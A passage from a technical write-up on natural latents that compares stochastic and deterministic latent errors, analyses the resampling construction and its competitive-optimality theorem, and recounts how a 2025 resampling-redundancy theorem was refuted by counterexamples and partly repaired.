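| Probability e that the bits differ | Constant latent | Copy latent | Best stochastic latent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.919 | 0.081 | 0.067 | 1.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.198 | 1.44 |
| 0.11 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 1.82 |
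| 0.15 | 0.390 | 0.610 | 0.281 | 1.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.278 | 0.722 | 0.252 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.811 | 0.189 | 1.00 |

From e = 0.25 upward, the constant latent is the best of all latents, deterministic or stochastic, as the curvature of the loss predicts. Noise helps most where copying and constant latents are equally bad. Harwood and Gillen noticed that the two error curves peak at slightly different values of e. The deterministic error is highest at e = 0.11, and the stochastic error near e = 0.14.

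### One case in full

Let X be a fair bit and let Y differ from it with probability 0.11. The outcomes (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 0.445, and (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 0.055. The constant latent has a total error of I(X;Y) = 0.5001 bits, and the copy latent has a total error of H(X|Y) = 0.4999 bits.

Now let Λ be 1 with probability 0.95 when both bits are 0, with probability 0.05 when both are 1, and with probability 0.5 when they disagree.

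For the redundancy error, consider someone who knows that X = 0. Y agrees with X 89 percent of the time, so Λ is 1 with probability

0.89 × 0.95 + 0.11 × 0.5 = 0.9005

Knowing X alone leaves 0.4674 bits of uncertainty about Λ. Knowing both X and Y leaves 0.2864 bits when they agree and 1 bit when they disagree, an average of 0.3649 bits. The difference, 0.1025 bits, is one redundancy error, the information Y adds about Λ once X is known. By symmetry, the other redundancy error is the same.

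To calculate the mediation error, suppose first that Λ = 1. The pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) then have probabilities 0.8455, 0.055, 0.055 and 0.0445. Each bit has an entropy of 0.4674 bits and the pair has an entropy of 0.8648 bits, so the error is 2 × 0.4674 − 0.8648 = 0.0700 bits. By symmetry, Λ = 0 gives the same value.

The total is 0.0700 + 2 × 0.1025 = 0.275 bits. The best deterministic latent costs 0.4999 bits, so the ratio is about 1.82.

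Most of the gain comes from two kinds of noise. The copy latent matches X whenever the bits disagree, which makes it harder to predict from Y alone. Choosing the latent's value by coin toss in those cases, and recording the shared value without error otherwise, lowers the total error from 0.50 to 0.40 bits. Almost all of what remains is redundancy error, 0.197 bits on each side, because seeing the second observable still helps a lot in predicting the latent. It helps less after adding 5 percent noise when the bits agree, which lowers the two redundancy errors by about 0.19 bits combined and raises the mediation error by only 0.065 bits.

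Harwood and Gillen report a peak ratio of 1.81792 at δ = 0.194986, which corresponds to e = 0.110028. At this point h(e) is exactly one half, so the constant and copy latents both have an error of half a bit. The best deterministic latent switches from one to the other here, which makes the peak a sharp corner.

### Whether a better latent exists

The example shows the pattern that Harwood and Gillen saw in their numerical results. Whenever δ was above 1/8, the optimizer set both entries for disagreeing bits to 0.5 and made the other two entries sum to one. They fixed this pattern by hand, which left one free parameter, and solved for it in Mathematica. The solution is a root of a degree-six polynomial whose coefficients are degree-four polynomials in δ.

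That polynomial follows from the first-order condition derived earlier for this pattern. If a is the probability of Λ = 1 when both bits are 0, and q = (1 − e)a + e/2 is the probability of Λ = 1 given that X = 0, cubing the condition gives

a³(1 − q)⁴ = (1 − a)³q⁴

This equation has degree seven in a. One of its roots, a = 1/2, corresponds to the constant latent, and dividing it out leaves the degree-six polynomial that Mathematica found. At e = 0.11 the solution is a ≈ 0.949, so the rounded value of 0.95 in the example is nearly optimal.

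Harwood and Gillen used the gradient and second derivatives of the total error with respect to all four entries to show that this solution is a local minimum. They suggested checking the other points where the gradient vanishes to prove that it is also the global minimum. That proof would cover only latents with two labels, but a latent for a pair of bits may need up to six.

A theorem from information theory closes both gaps. In *Gray–Wyner and Mutual Information Regions for Doubly Symmetric Binary Sources*, Yu (2022) proved a conjecture that Robert Gray and Aaron Wyner made in 1974 about this pair of bits. It gives the smallest I(X,Y;Λ) among all latents that carry at least given amounts of information about X and about Y. Yu remarks that the first-order equations are hard to solve directly because they contain logarithms, and instead replaces the mutual informations with KL divergences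 from a well-chosen auxiliary distribution.

Yu does not discuss natural latents, but global optimality follows in a few steps:

- The total error depends only on I(X;Λ), I(Y;Λ) and I(X,Y;Λ). For given values of I(X;Λ) and I(Y;Λ), the best latent is the one with the smallest I(X,Y;Λ).
- Exchanging the roles of X and Y turns any best latent into another best latent. Tossing a coin between the two and recording the toss gives a third, which carries equal information about X and about Y. It is therefore enough to search among latents with I(X;Λ) = I(Y;Λ).
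- For these latents, Yu's minimum is the value that Harwood and Gillen's one-parameter latent achieves, up to the point where X and Y become independent given Λ. Putting still more information into Λ only raises the total error.

Therefore, no latent with any number of labels beats theirs on fair bits. Together with the ring argument for deterministic latents, this means both of their curves are optimal and 1.818 is the worst ratio for this family of tables.

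Unequal marginals are less well understood. Harwood and Gillen found that changing the marginals altered the graphs but did not produce a larger ratio. They also found that the bound on the deterministic error is not tight when the probabilities are far from one half, though it is not extremely loose. The two alarms described earlier are an example of this. A copy latent has an error of 0.0083 bits, which is more than the constant latent's error. A latent that records whether both alarms sounded has a lower error than either, and it can be computed from X and Y together but not from either alone.

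### Tables with three values

A larger table might allow a larger ratio, so Harwood and Gillen also searched over 3×3 tables. An outer loop proposed tables by Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next table. For each table, an inner loop looked for the best stochastic latent and the best deterministic latent. The searches ran for tens of hours. The largest ratios clustered around 1.79, apart from a few higher ones that arose because the inner loop had stopped at bad local minima.

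The maximum for 3×3 tables can't be 1.79. A 2×2 table is a 3×3 table in which one value of each observable never occurs, so the worst ratio for 3×3 tables must be at least 1.818. Either the outer loop missed the worst tables or the inner loop computed their ratios inaccurately. Lorell's later tests, reported in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, repeatedly gave 1.838, and computer-checked proofs have since shown that the worst ratio over all finite tables is above 1.9. The search was useful evidence that the ratio does not grow without limit, but it gave a poor estimate of the upper limit.

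Harwood and Gillen say that their optimizer met many local optima and that the problem got much worse as the tables grew. The formula for the total error explains part of this. Suppose we split one label λ into two, and let S record which half applies. The total error changes by

P(λ) [ 3 I(X,Y;S|Λ=λ) − 2 I(X;S|Λ=λ) − 2 I(Y;S|Λ=λ) ]

The same expression determines whether a constant latent can be improved, but here it is applied to the distribution of X and Y given λ. An optimizer can therefore fail to split any label in use for the same reason that it can miss the two alarms, which is that small changes increase the error even though a large one would reduce it. For larger tables, using more labels usually lowers the error, but it also gives the optimizer more places to get stuck.

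The problem is worse for the deterministic search. On a table without zeros, every function of a single observable is a local minimum, and the number of these functions already increases from 3 for a 2×2 table to 9 for a 3×3 table.

Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute*, prove that a related problem is NP-hard: finding the smallest I(X,Y;Λ) among latents with zero mediation error. This minimum is Wyner's common information. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran note that it equals I(X;Y) plus the smallest sum of stochastic redundancy errors that a latent with zero mediation error can have. For bits that differ one time in ten, that sum is 0.342 bits, based on the figures in *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*.

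Bruno and Vaccaro prove that computing the minimum is NP-hard, so a fast general algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody expects a fast algorithm. If X and Y are independent given Λ, the cells in which a given label can occur must form a rectangle, meaning a set of rows crossed with a set of columns. Finding the best latent can then require finding the largest rectangle of nonzero cells in the table, which is itself a hard problem. The problem stays hard even when every cell has positive probability. The theorem concerns exact mediators and does not directly cover the unweighted total error, which allows some mediation error, but it is still a reason to doubt that a better optimizer would make large tables easy.

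A stuck inner loop can bias the ratio in either direction. Stopping the stochastic search too early leaves the denominator too large and the ratio too low, while stopping the deterministic search too early leaves the numerator too large and the ratio too high. The false peaks that Harwood and Gillen discarded must therefore have involved a failed deterministic search. Because the outer loop favored tables with high ratios, it would have tended to select these failures. Suspiciously high ratios are likely to be rechecked, but ratios that are too low go unnoticed, so the errors that remain after checking mostly make the worst case look milder than it is.

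For small tables, enumeration removes the upward bias. The nine cells of a 3×3 table can be grouped in 21,147 ways, few enough to evaluate them all. Once the deterministic optimum is known exactly, any stochastic latent gives a valid lower limit on that table's ratio, even if it is far from optimal. A 4×4 table has more than ten billion groupings, so enumeration quickly becomes impractical as tables grow.

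### Strings that share some of their bits

In the binary experiments, the stochastic error rose and fell roughly with min[I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X)]. Harwood and Gillen hoped to turn this into a proof. If the stochastic error were always at least 1/n of that minimum, for some fixed n, then a constant or copy latent would always have an error within a factor of n of the best stochastic latent's error, and the claim would follow.

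A commenter on their post showed that this can't work in general. Let X and Y be strings of 2k fair bits that share their first k bits, with all the other bits independent. The shared bits form an exact natural latent, because each string determines them and the strings are independent given them. But I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) are all k bits. The constant latent omits the shared bits, while a copy of either string includes k private bits that are independent of the other string. The bound can therefore be arbitrarily large even when the best error is zero. Harwood and Gillen accepted the point.

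The example is consistent with the claim, because the shared bits are also a deterministic latent, but it limits what one can infer from binary tables. On a 2×2 table, the bound is zero whenever an exact natural latent exists, since X and Y must then be either independent or copies of each other. With three values per observable, the bound can be positive even when an exact natural latent exists. Suppose X and Y are both 1 with probability 1/3, and otherwise each is independently 2 or 3 with equal probability. Whether the value is 1 is an exact natural latent, but the bound is 2/3 of a bit.

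A sharper version of the bound handles these cases. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran prove that the region of tension can meet the axes closer to the origin than the constant and copy latents do. One can replace the constant with the most detailed variable that X and Y each determine, and the copy of X with only the part of X that affects the distribution of Y. For the two strings, both replacements are the k shared bits, and the error is zero. On a binary table with no zeros and some dependence, the only variable that both observables determine is a constant, and all of X affects the distribution of Y, so the sharper bound is the same as the old one.

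A little noise undoes the improvement. Suppose each shared bit differs between the strings one time in a thousand, and each pair of private bits agrees 51 percent of the time instead of 50. Every combination of strings is now possible, so only constants can be computed with certainty from each string separately, and every bit of X has some effect on Y. The sharper bound goes back up to about 0.989k bits. But the first k bits of X are still a deterministic latent with a total error of only about 0.012k bits, more than eighty times smaller. A search on larger tables therefore has to include latents that record only part of an observable, which binary observables are too small to test.

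## Building a latent by resampling every observable

A gradient search that returns a poor latent leaves open whether a better one exists. The construction in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* needs no optimizer and can help to settle that question. For each observable Xi, we draw a new value X′i from the distribution of Xi given all the other observables:

P(X′|X) = Πi P(Xi = x′i | all Xj with j ≠ i)

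Every draw uses the original values of the other observables, and the draws are independent given those values. The latent is the whole vector X′ = (X′1, ..., X′n).

Suppose X1, X2 and X3 are batches of 500 rolls of one biased die. To get X′1, we compute the posterior distribution of the bias from the 1000 rolls in X2 and X3, draw one bias from it, and simulate 500 rolls of a die with that bias. We get X′2 the same way from X1 and X3, and X′3 from X1 and X2, drawing a new bias each time. Each face comes up about as often in the 1500 simulated rolls as in the real ones, but the rolls are in a different order.

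We can think of each observable as shared information plus private noise. When we discard X1, the other batches still contain the shared information, so the redrawn batch recovers it. They contain nothing about X1's private noise, so fresh noise replaces it. The replacement is not perfect. For long batches, a normal approximation gives X′ a strong redundancy error of about 0.77 bits per free parameter of the die, compared with 0.79 for the bias itself. The mediation error of X′ is about 0.08 bits per parameter, compared with zero for the bias.

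An earlier post, *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, repeatedly resamples one variable at a time and examines what information survives. If one variable is a coin toss and the other is a perfect written record of it, the result is never lost. If the record is wrong one time in ten, each round has roughly a 20 percent chance of losing the result, and almost nothing is left after 100 rounds. With many measurements of one stick, the average drifts only slightly in each round, so how much survives depends on whether the rounds outnumber the measurements. Resampling every variable once avoids having to choose a number of rounds.

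The noise in the draws is essential. Wentworth and Lorell, who first stated the construction as a conjecture, show why by using the observed frequencies of all the rolls in place of the bias. Anyone who knows these frequencies and all the rolls except one can work out the missing roll by counting, so the frequencies fail both conditions. Their last digits contain too much detail about the particular rolls, and random sampling removes that detail.

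### Why small redundancy errors are enough

An ordinary latent has to pass separate tests for mediation and redundancy. For X′, small strong redundancy errors guarantee a small mediation error. To see why, let Rj stand for all the observables except Xj. The strong redundancy error for Xj is

I(X′;Rj|Xj) = H(Rj|Xj) − H(Rj|Xj,X′)

Because we drew X′j from the distribution of Xj given Rj, the new value has the same joint distribution with Rj as the old one. So H(Rj|Xj) = H(Rj|X′j). Knowing the whole of X′ leaves at most as much uncertainty about Rj as knowing X′j, which gives

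I(X′;Rj|Xj) ≥ H(Rj|X′) − H(Rj|Xj,X′) = I(Xj;Rj|X′)

The right-hand side is the dependence that remains between Xj and the other observables given X′. Summing these terms over all j gives an upper bound on the total mediation error. The argument works for any number of observables, including two.

### Competitive optimality

The second theorem compares X′ with every other latent. Suppose some latent Λ has mediation error ε_med and strong redundancy errors of at most ε_red. Then the strong redundancy errors of X′ are at most

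9 ε_med + 7 ε_red

This property is called competitive optimality. X′ may not be the best latent, but it is worse than the best by at most a bounded amount. So if X′ has large redundancy errors, no good natural latent exists.

The proof needs at least three observables. It begins by showing that if Λ is a good natural latent, each observable nearly mediates between any two others:

I(X2;X3|X1) ≤ I(X2;Λ|X1) + I(X2;X3|X1,Λ) ≤ ε_red + ε_med

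X1 reveals Λ, and Λ accounts for what X2 and X3 share. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell suggest searching datasets for triples of variables with this property.

It follows that X′3, which we drew using X1 and X2, depends almost entirely on information that either one contains alone. Any two observables therefore give nearly as much information about X′ as all three do, which is weak redundancy. Information available from every pair must pass through Λ, so Λ nearly mediates between X and X′. Any single observable reveals Λ, and so gives nearly all the information about X′ that the observables give together.

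Wentworth and Lorell carry out these steps with diagrams of factorizations, using rules from *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* that also track how the errors add up. They later marked a minor rule, about reordering variables within a diagram, as wrong in general. The theorem does not depend on that rule, because for three observables one can prove it directly, with smaller coefficients.

The components of X′ are independent given the observables, so the redundancy error of X′ for X1 is at most the sum of the errors of its components.

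- X′3 depends only on X1 and X2, and has the same joint distribution with them as X3 does. Its error is I(X3;X2|X1), which is at most ε_med + ε_red. The same holds for X′2.
- X′1 is harder because its draw does not use X1. Applying the chain rule for mutual information several times shows that its error is at most I(X2;Λ|X1) + I(X2;X3|X1,Λ) + I(X1;X2|X3) + I(X1;X3|X2). The first two terms together are at most ε_med + ε_red, and so is each of the last two.

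The total is at most 5(ε_med + ε_red). With n observables, the same argument gives a coefficient of n + 2.

The errors of X′ can show that no good latent exists. For example, let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let X3 indicate whether they are equal. Any two of the bits determine the third, so resampling returns the original values and X′ = X. Each strong redundancy error is one bit, so by the theorem no latent can have errors close to zero. The inequality for I(X2;X3|X1) gives a specific bound. Its left-hand side is one bit, so ε_med + ε_red is at least one bit for every latent.

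### Two observables and the 2025 counterexample

The second theorem does not extend to two observables, although Wentworth and Lorell expected it to and invited readers to prove it. Let Y be a random string of 40 bits, and let X equal Y half the time and be blank otherwise. The copy latent Λ = X has a total error of one bit, because someone who knows Y is unsure only whether X is blank.

X′ does much worse. It includes a second record of Y, drawn from P(X|Y), which is blank or complete independently of the first. X is blank half the time, and then it gives no information about Y. In half of those cases the second record contains all 40 bits, so the redundancy error is 40/4 = 10 bits. This error grows without limit as the string gets longer, while the copy latent's error stays at one bit.

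Adding a third observable that exactly duplicates X, including its blanks, prevents this because the redrawn record then has to match the duplicate. The largest redundancy error of X′ falls to one bit.

This failure is closely related to a mistake in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, a 2025 post by Wentworth and Lorell. They claimed that redrawing a latent from one observable increases its redundancy errors by at most a constant factor, but Gillen and Harwood found a counterexample. The counterexample does not affect the theorem about X′ for three or more observables, because the proof never redraws a latent from a single observable. With only two observables, however, X′1 is exactly the copy latent of X redrawn from Y.

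### The Gaussian test

Wentworth and Lorell checked the construction on the system of 24 noisy readings described earlier. The known latent is θ, the quantity that the readings measure. Their code received only the covariance matrix of the readings. From it, the code computed the joint covariance of X and X′, and then the KL error of each condition. The results, in bits, were:

| Error | Known latent θ | X′ |
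|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 | 0.001 |
| Strong redundancy | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Weak redundancy | 0.0304 | 0.0301 |

X′ closely matches the known latent, θ, even though the code that builds X′ makes no reference to θ. The formulas for normal distributions show why. X′ carries 3.29 bits about the readings, and θ carries 3.30. Of the 3.29 bits, about 3.26 concern the average reading and only 0.03 concern differences between readings, which are private noise.

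This was a very easy test of the theorem, though. With θ as the comparison, the bound on the strong redundancy error of X′ is 7 × 2.139, or about 15 bits. X′ carries only 3.29 bits about the readings in total, so its error could not have come close to that.

The result also does little to rule out better latents. According to Wentworth and Lorell, it rules out any latent for which 9 ε_med + 7 ε_red is below 2.13 bits. For a latent that mediates perfectly, this excludes only redundancy errors below about 0.30 bits. The best latent anyone has exhibited is at about 2.13 bits, so the result doesn't rule out one several times better. Their proof also uses three observables, so applying its coefficients to 24 needs a further argument.

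The first step of the proof provides a better certificate and avoids that difficulty. It applies equally to groups of observables, so we can fix one reading and divide the other 23 into groups of 11 and 12. Given the fixed reading, the two groups still share 1.21 bits. Every latent for this system must therefore satisfy

ε_med + ε_red ≥ 1.21 bits

A perfect mediator must have a strong redundancy error of at least 1.21 bits, so θ's error is within a factor of two of the best possible. This result confirms Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion and rules out far more. Computing the limit does not require X′.

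### Costs and uses

Resampling requires finding every conditional distribution P(Xi | all the others) instead of searching for a latent. For normal variables, these distributions can be calculated from the covariance matrix with linear algebra. For a small table, they can be calculated by dividing its entries by row or column sums. A large system requires a model that predicts each variable from the rest. Building one is easier when each variable interacts directly with only a few neighbors, as in the physical systems that *Abstractions as Redundant Information* considers, because the model then needs only those neighbors to predict the variable.

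X′ is also as large as the data. For 24 binary observables, it can take more than 16 million values, even if the observables share only one bit. A gradient search over the same table would have to handle as many cells, but it could return a latent with only two values. The shared information in X′ is spread across its components, and someone still has to extract a summary, such as the average reading.

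On small tables, gradient search also gives lower errors than resampling. For two fair bits that differ with probability 0.11, X′ has a total error of about 0.52 bits. The best stochastic latent has an error of 0.275 bits, and even the constant and copy latents have 0.50.

The fresh noise also makes X′ useless as a deterministic natural latent. Knowing all 1500 real die rolls still leaves thousands of bits of uncertainty about the simulated ones if the die is close to fair. In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell accept that requiring determinism rules out the resampling construction.

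When a reader asked Wentworth how to use the construction to find natural latents in Llama, a large language model, he replied that people would typically find a candidate signal by whatever method they liked and then check it against the conditions. He had previously thought the construction's central use was calculating latents, but now expected it to help mainly when someone needs to rule out better latents. He gave the example of someone who designs a toy environment with known natural latents, trains a system in it, and wants to be sure that the system cannot learn a better latent than the intended one.

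## Resampling a latent from one observable

The construction of X′ redraws every observable. A simpler operation leaves the observables alone and redraws a latent that we already have. Given Λ, we discard its value, look only at Y, and draw a new value Λ′ from P(Λ|Y). The joint distribution becomes

P(X, Y, Λ′=λ) = P(X,Y) P(Λ=λ|Y)

Given Y, the only remaining randomness in Λ′ is fresh noise, so X gives no further information about Λ′ and the redundancy error I(Λ′;X|Y) is exactly zero. An exact condition is much easier to use in a proof than an approximate one, and the failed proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* began with this step.

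The other redundancy error, I(Λ′;Y|X), can grow. Intuitively it shouldn't grow much, because if X and Y each reveal nearly everything about Λ, then P(Λ|Y) is usually close to P(Λ|X,Y), and drawing from one should be about as good as drawing from the other. Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, from August 2025, turned this intuition into a theorem, but the theorem is false. It stated that if both redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε, and every combination of values has positive probability, then I(Λ′;Y|X) is at most 9ε.

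### The argument for a factor of nine

The proof first shrinks all the errors. Let Γ equal Λ with probability p and otherwise be a blank that carries no information. This multiplies every redundancy error by p, both before and after resampling. Any counterexample to the bound therefore yields others with arbitrarily small errors, so it is enough to prove the bound for very small errors.

The second step replaces KL divergence with a distance. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions is

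H²(P,Q) = Σ (√P − √Q)²

which is the ordinary squared distance between two lists of square roots. When P and Q are nearly equal in every cell, D(P||Q) is approximately 2H²(P,Q).

The rest is geometry. The new error depends on the distance from P(Λ|Y) to P(Λ′|X), and one can get from the first to the second in three moves:

- from P(Λ|Y) to P(Λ|X,Y), which is the original error for Y;
- from P(Λ|X,Y) to P(Λ|X), which is the original error for X;
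- from P(Λ|X) to P(Λ′|X).

For the third move, P(Λ|X) is the average of P(Λ|X,Y) over the values of Y that occur with X, and P(Λ′|X) is the same average of P(Λ|Y). Averaging can't increase the distance between distributions, so the third move is no longer than the first. Each move is at most √(ε/2) long, so the whole path is at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring that and doubling the result gives 9ε.

### The numerical support

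Wentworth and Lorell also looked for the worst case numerically. They fixed the sum of the two original errors and varied the joint distribution of the observables and the latent with an optimizer to make the new error as large as possible. On the steepest part of the resulting curve, a sum of about 0.005 nats gave a new error of about 0.02, a ratio of 4. The sum is at most twice the larger error, so this suggested a bound of about 8ε, close to the 9ε they had proved.

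They expected to improve on the factor of nine, and guessed that a shorter path in the geometric step would bring it down to four. In the worst tables, one original error was five to ten times the other, so the new error was only four to five times the larger one. When they added the mediation error to the sum, the largest ratio fell to roughly one, apart from an unexplained irregularity near 0.4.

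The first step of their proof is a reason to be wary of this plot. Shrinking a latent leaves the ratio unchanged, so the largest possible ratio can only rise as the errors get smaller. The worst case is therefore at the far left of the plot, next to zero, where the optimizer had the most trouble. Even if the ratio grew slowly without limit there, the curve would still look almost straight.

### How the ratio grows without limit

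In October 2025, while working through the proof with Harwood, Gillen posted a table in which the new error was more than ten times the larger of the two original errors. A simplified table shows how this happens.

Let X indicate whether a machine is on, which it is half the time, and let Y indicate whether its warning light is on. The light is always on when the machine is, and with a small probability s it also comes on by mistake with the machine off. The latent Λ is 0 when the machine is off and a fair coin toss when the machine is on.

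Someone who knows X can predict Λ as well as someone who knows both X and Y, so the redundancy error for X is zero. Someone who sees only the light treats Λ as a coin toss whenever the light is on. This prediction is wrong only when the light is on by mistake. Λ is then certain to be 0, so the error is one bit each time, and the redundancy error for Y is about s bits.

Now we redraw the latent Λ′ from Y. When the light is on by mistake, Λ′ is 1 about half the time. Given only that the machine is off, the probability that Λ′ = 1 is about s, so each such case contributes about log₂(1/s) bits. The new error is about s(½ log₂(1/s) − 0.28) bits.

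| Probability s of a mistaken light | New error divided by original error |
|---|---|
| one in a thousand | 4.7 |
| one in a million | 9.7 |
| one in a billion | 14.7 |
| one in a trillion | 19.7 |

The ratio rises by one each time s falls by a factor of four. This table contains zeros, which the theorem excluded, but replacing them with small enough positive numbers changes the errors as little as we like. At a sum of 0.005 nats, where Wentworth and Lorell read off a ratio of 4, this example gives about 3.3. Their plot was consistent with an unbounded ratio.

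While checking the counterexample, Wentworth and Lorell calculated the limit for a family of tables without zeros. It corresponds to these probabilities:

| Values of the observables | Λ = 0 | Λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0, Y = 0 | d | c |
| X = 0, Y = 1 | rb | b |
| X = 1, Y = 0 | c | c |
| X = 1, Y = 1 | a | a |

Here b = 10c, and d is whatever value makes the total equal one. As c goes to zero, the ratio of the new error to the sum of the original errors approaches 5(r + 1)/11, which grows without bound as r increases.

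The largest errors come from cases where Λ = 1 but an observer considered that nearly impossible, and each such case contributes about ln(1/c) nats. Before resampling, this happens with probability b to an observer who knows that X = 0, and with probability c to one who knows that Y = 0, for a total of 11c. After resampling, Λ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whenever X = 0 and Y = 1, so the first probability becomes (r + 1)b/2, or 5(r + 1)c.

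The ratio approaches this limit extremely slowly. Wentworth and Lorell tried a = 1/4, c = 10⁻⁹¹ and r = 20 million. The ratio at those values is only about 137, while the limit for that r is about nine million.

The claim also fails when good mediation is required. Another of Gillen and Harwood's tables has a new error 3.39 times the sum of all three original errors, or 9.77 times the largest of them, whereas the earlier search had suggested a factor of about one. They soon gave an example in which the ratio goes to infinity. The 40-bit string from the previous section is another counterexample, since its copy latent mediates perfectly but its error rises from one bit to ten when it is redrawn from Y. With n equally likely strings in place of 2⁴⁰, the ratio is log₂(n)/4. This exceeds one only when n is above 16, so a search over small tables would not find a violation of this kind.

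### Where the proof fails

The approximation D ≈ 2H² requires Q/P to be close to one in every cell. The shrinking step doesn't ensure this, because it scales P and Q down together and leaves their ratio unchanged.

Suppose P gives a rare outcome the probability zp and Q gives it zq. As z goes to zero, D and H² both shrink in proportion to z, so the relative error of the approximation stays the same. However small z becomes, D is about 2.2 times 2H² if p is a hundred times q, and about 6.4 times 2H² if p is a million times q. The ratio grows because the logarithm in D has no upper limit, while the rare outcome can add at most 2zp to 2H² when q is smaller than p.

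Gillen and Harwood found the problem in the third-order term of the expansion. Wentworth and Lorell first replied that this might not be fatal, because the expansion multiplies the term by a probability that goes to zero. Later the same day they agreed that it was fatal, because the terms the approximation keeps shrink at the same rate as the one it drops.

The geometric part of the argument is correct. KL divergence is never smaller than the squared Hellinger distance H², so the first two moves in the path each have length at most √ε, and the three together have length at most 3√ε. The squared Hellinger version of the new error is therefore at most 9ε, but the conversion back to KL divergence fails.

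A comment under the later post that repaired the claim explains the failure by how KL divergence weights the log-ratio, which it averages under its first argument. The original errors use the original distribution, so a combination of values that is very rare under it contributes little, even if the approximation is badly wrong there. Resampling can make that combination much more common, and the new error weights the log-ratio there by the higher probability. In the machine example, Λ = 1 with the machine off and the light on never occurs originally, but occurs with probability s/2 after resampling.

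### Why both teams distrusted the counterexamples

In their own searches, Wentworth and Lorell had already found tables like Gillen and Harwood's, apparent violations with nearly all the probability on one outcome, and had dismissed them as numerical error. Gillen and Harwood nearly did the same. One of them spent a full day looking for a bug in code written with NumPy, a Python library for ordinary numerical arithmetic, before starting to doubt the theorem. By then they had worked through the proof, felt sure of every step, and were only looking for evidence that the bound could be tightened.

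It was reasonable to suspect rounding error. Standard double-precision numbers carry about 16 significant digits, so adding 10⁻⁹¹ to one half leaves it unchanged. In the table with c = 10⁻⁹¹, all the redundancy errors are below 10⁻⁸⁰ nats, while rounding in the terms for the largest cells can be around 10⁻¹⁷. In double precision, the computed errors would be almost pure noise, and some might be negative.

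Gillen and Harwood therefore switched to SymPy, a symbolic algebra library that can calculate to as many digits as the user requests. But they found that SymPy sometimes dropped precision without warning, which had distorted their KL divergences a couple of times. The symbolic limit 5(r + 1)/11 is better evidence than any single evaluation, because it involves no rounding and anyone can check the leading terms by hand.

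However, a probability of one in a million is enough to break the factor of nine in the machine example, and double precision can handle that. Getting an optimizer to find such a table is harder.

Plain gradient descent changes small softmax probabilities slowly. If p is a small unwanted probability and the loss changes by about G per unit of p, each step raises 1/p by about G times the learning rate. With G near one and a learning rate of 0.1, reducing p to one in a million takes about ten million steps, and a few thousand steps reduce it only to a few thousandths. The Adam optimizer largely avoids this slowdown by dividing each gradient by a running average of its size, but its usual settings add a small constant to the denominator, which slows it again once gradients fall to around 10⁻⁸.

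Clamped logarithms are another obstacle. Programmers often replace any probability below some floor, such as 10⁻¹⁰, with the floor itself. This prevents infinite values, but it also makes the gradient zero below the floor and limits how surprising any outcome can be. With s no smaller than 10⁻¹⁰, the ratio in the machine example stops at about 16, and someone looking at the results would conclude that a finite bound exists.

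The tolerance for rounding error can also hide a real violation. In the machine example, the new error exceeds nine times the original error by at most about 7 × 10⁻⁷ bits, so a script that ignores discrepancies below 10⁻⁶ bits would pass the false theorem on every version of this example. A test of a claim about ratios should compare the ratios and set its tolerance relative to the size of the errors.

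Gradient search is safer for minimizing a latent's total error on a fixed table than for finding the table with the worst ratio. If the optimizer misses tiny probabilities while minimizing total error, the result is usually only slightly off. A search for the worst ratio can miss the whole effect, because the worst tables may be those where the numerator and denominator both approach zero.

### Applying both conditions in turn

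Within days of the counterexample, Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than 80 percent likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. They first considered redefining the error to measure only predictions about the observables, by summing out the latent before taking the KL divergence. Gillen asked whether that would make the redundancy conditions trivial. It would, because summing P(X,Y)P(Λ|X) over Λ always returns P(X,Y), so every latent would have zero redundancy error.

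A more successful idea was to keep KL divergence but measure everything from the original distribution P. Define

Q = P(X,Y) P(Λ|Y)

S = P(X,Y) P(Λ|X)

R = P(X,Y) Q(Λ|X)

Q is the distribution that resampling from Y produces. S satisfies the other redundancy condition instead. R applies the two in turn, first drawing the latent from Y and then making it depend on X alone. The theorem, which Wentworth and Lorell posted in the comments of *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* after a session with a language model, is

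D(P||R) ≤ D(P||Q) + D(P||S)

The two terms on the right are the original redundancy errors, I(Λ;X|Y) and I(Λ;Y|X).

The proof has two steps. First, the ratio S/R depends only on X and Λ, and P and S give these two variables the same joint distribution. Averaging ln(S/R) under P or under S therefore gives the same number, and

D(P||R) = D(P||S) + D(S||R)

Second, S(Λ|X) is the average of P(Λ|X,Y) over Y given X, and R(Λ|X) is the same average of P(Λ|Y). Averaging both arguments can't increase a KL divergence, so D(S||R) ≤ D(P||Q). Substituting this into the first equation proves the theorem.

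The refuted claim was about D(Q||R), the redundancy error of the resampled latent. The theorem bounds D(P||R), so it limits how badly R describes the original latent but not how badly it describes the resampled one. In the machine example with s equal to one in a million, D(P||R) is about 0.7 millionths of a bit and D(Q||R) is 9.7 millionths.

Wentworth and Lorell had begun with a more ambitious conjecture, that one could chain any two factorizations in this way at a cost of at most a constant times the sum of their errors. Lorell found numerical counterexamples for general graphs. The version that applies one redundancy condition and then mediation survived a quick numerical test, which suggested a constant of one, and a short argument proves it. If we factor Q into Q(Λ)Q(X|Λ)Q(Y|Λ), the divergence of P from the result is

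I(X;Y|Λ) + E[ D(P(X|Λ) || Q(X|Λ)) ]

because Q(Λ) and Q(Y|Λ) are the same as in P. The second term compares two distributions over X alone, and it can't be larger than the same comparison made over X and Y together, which is I(Λ;X|Y). The total is therefore at most the mediation error plus one redundancy error.

### A theorem with a different divergence

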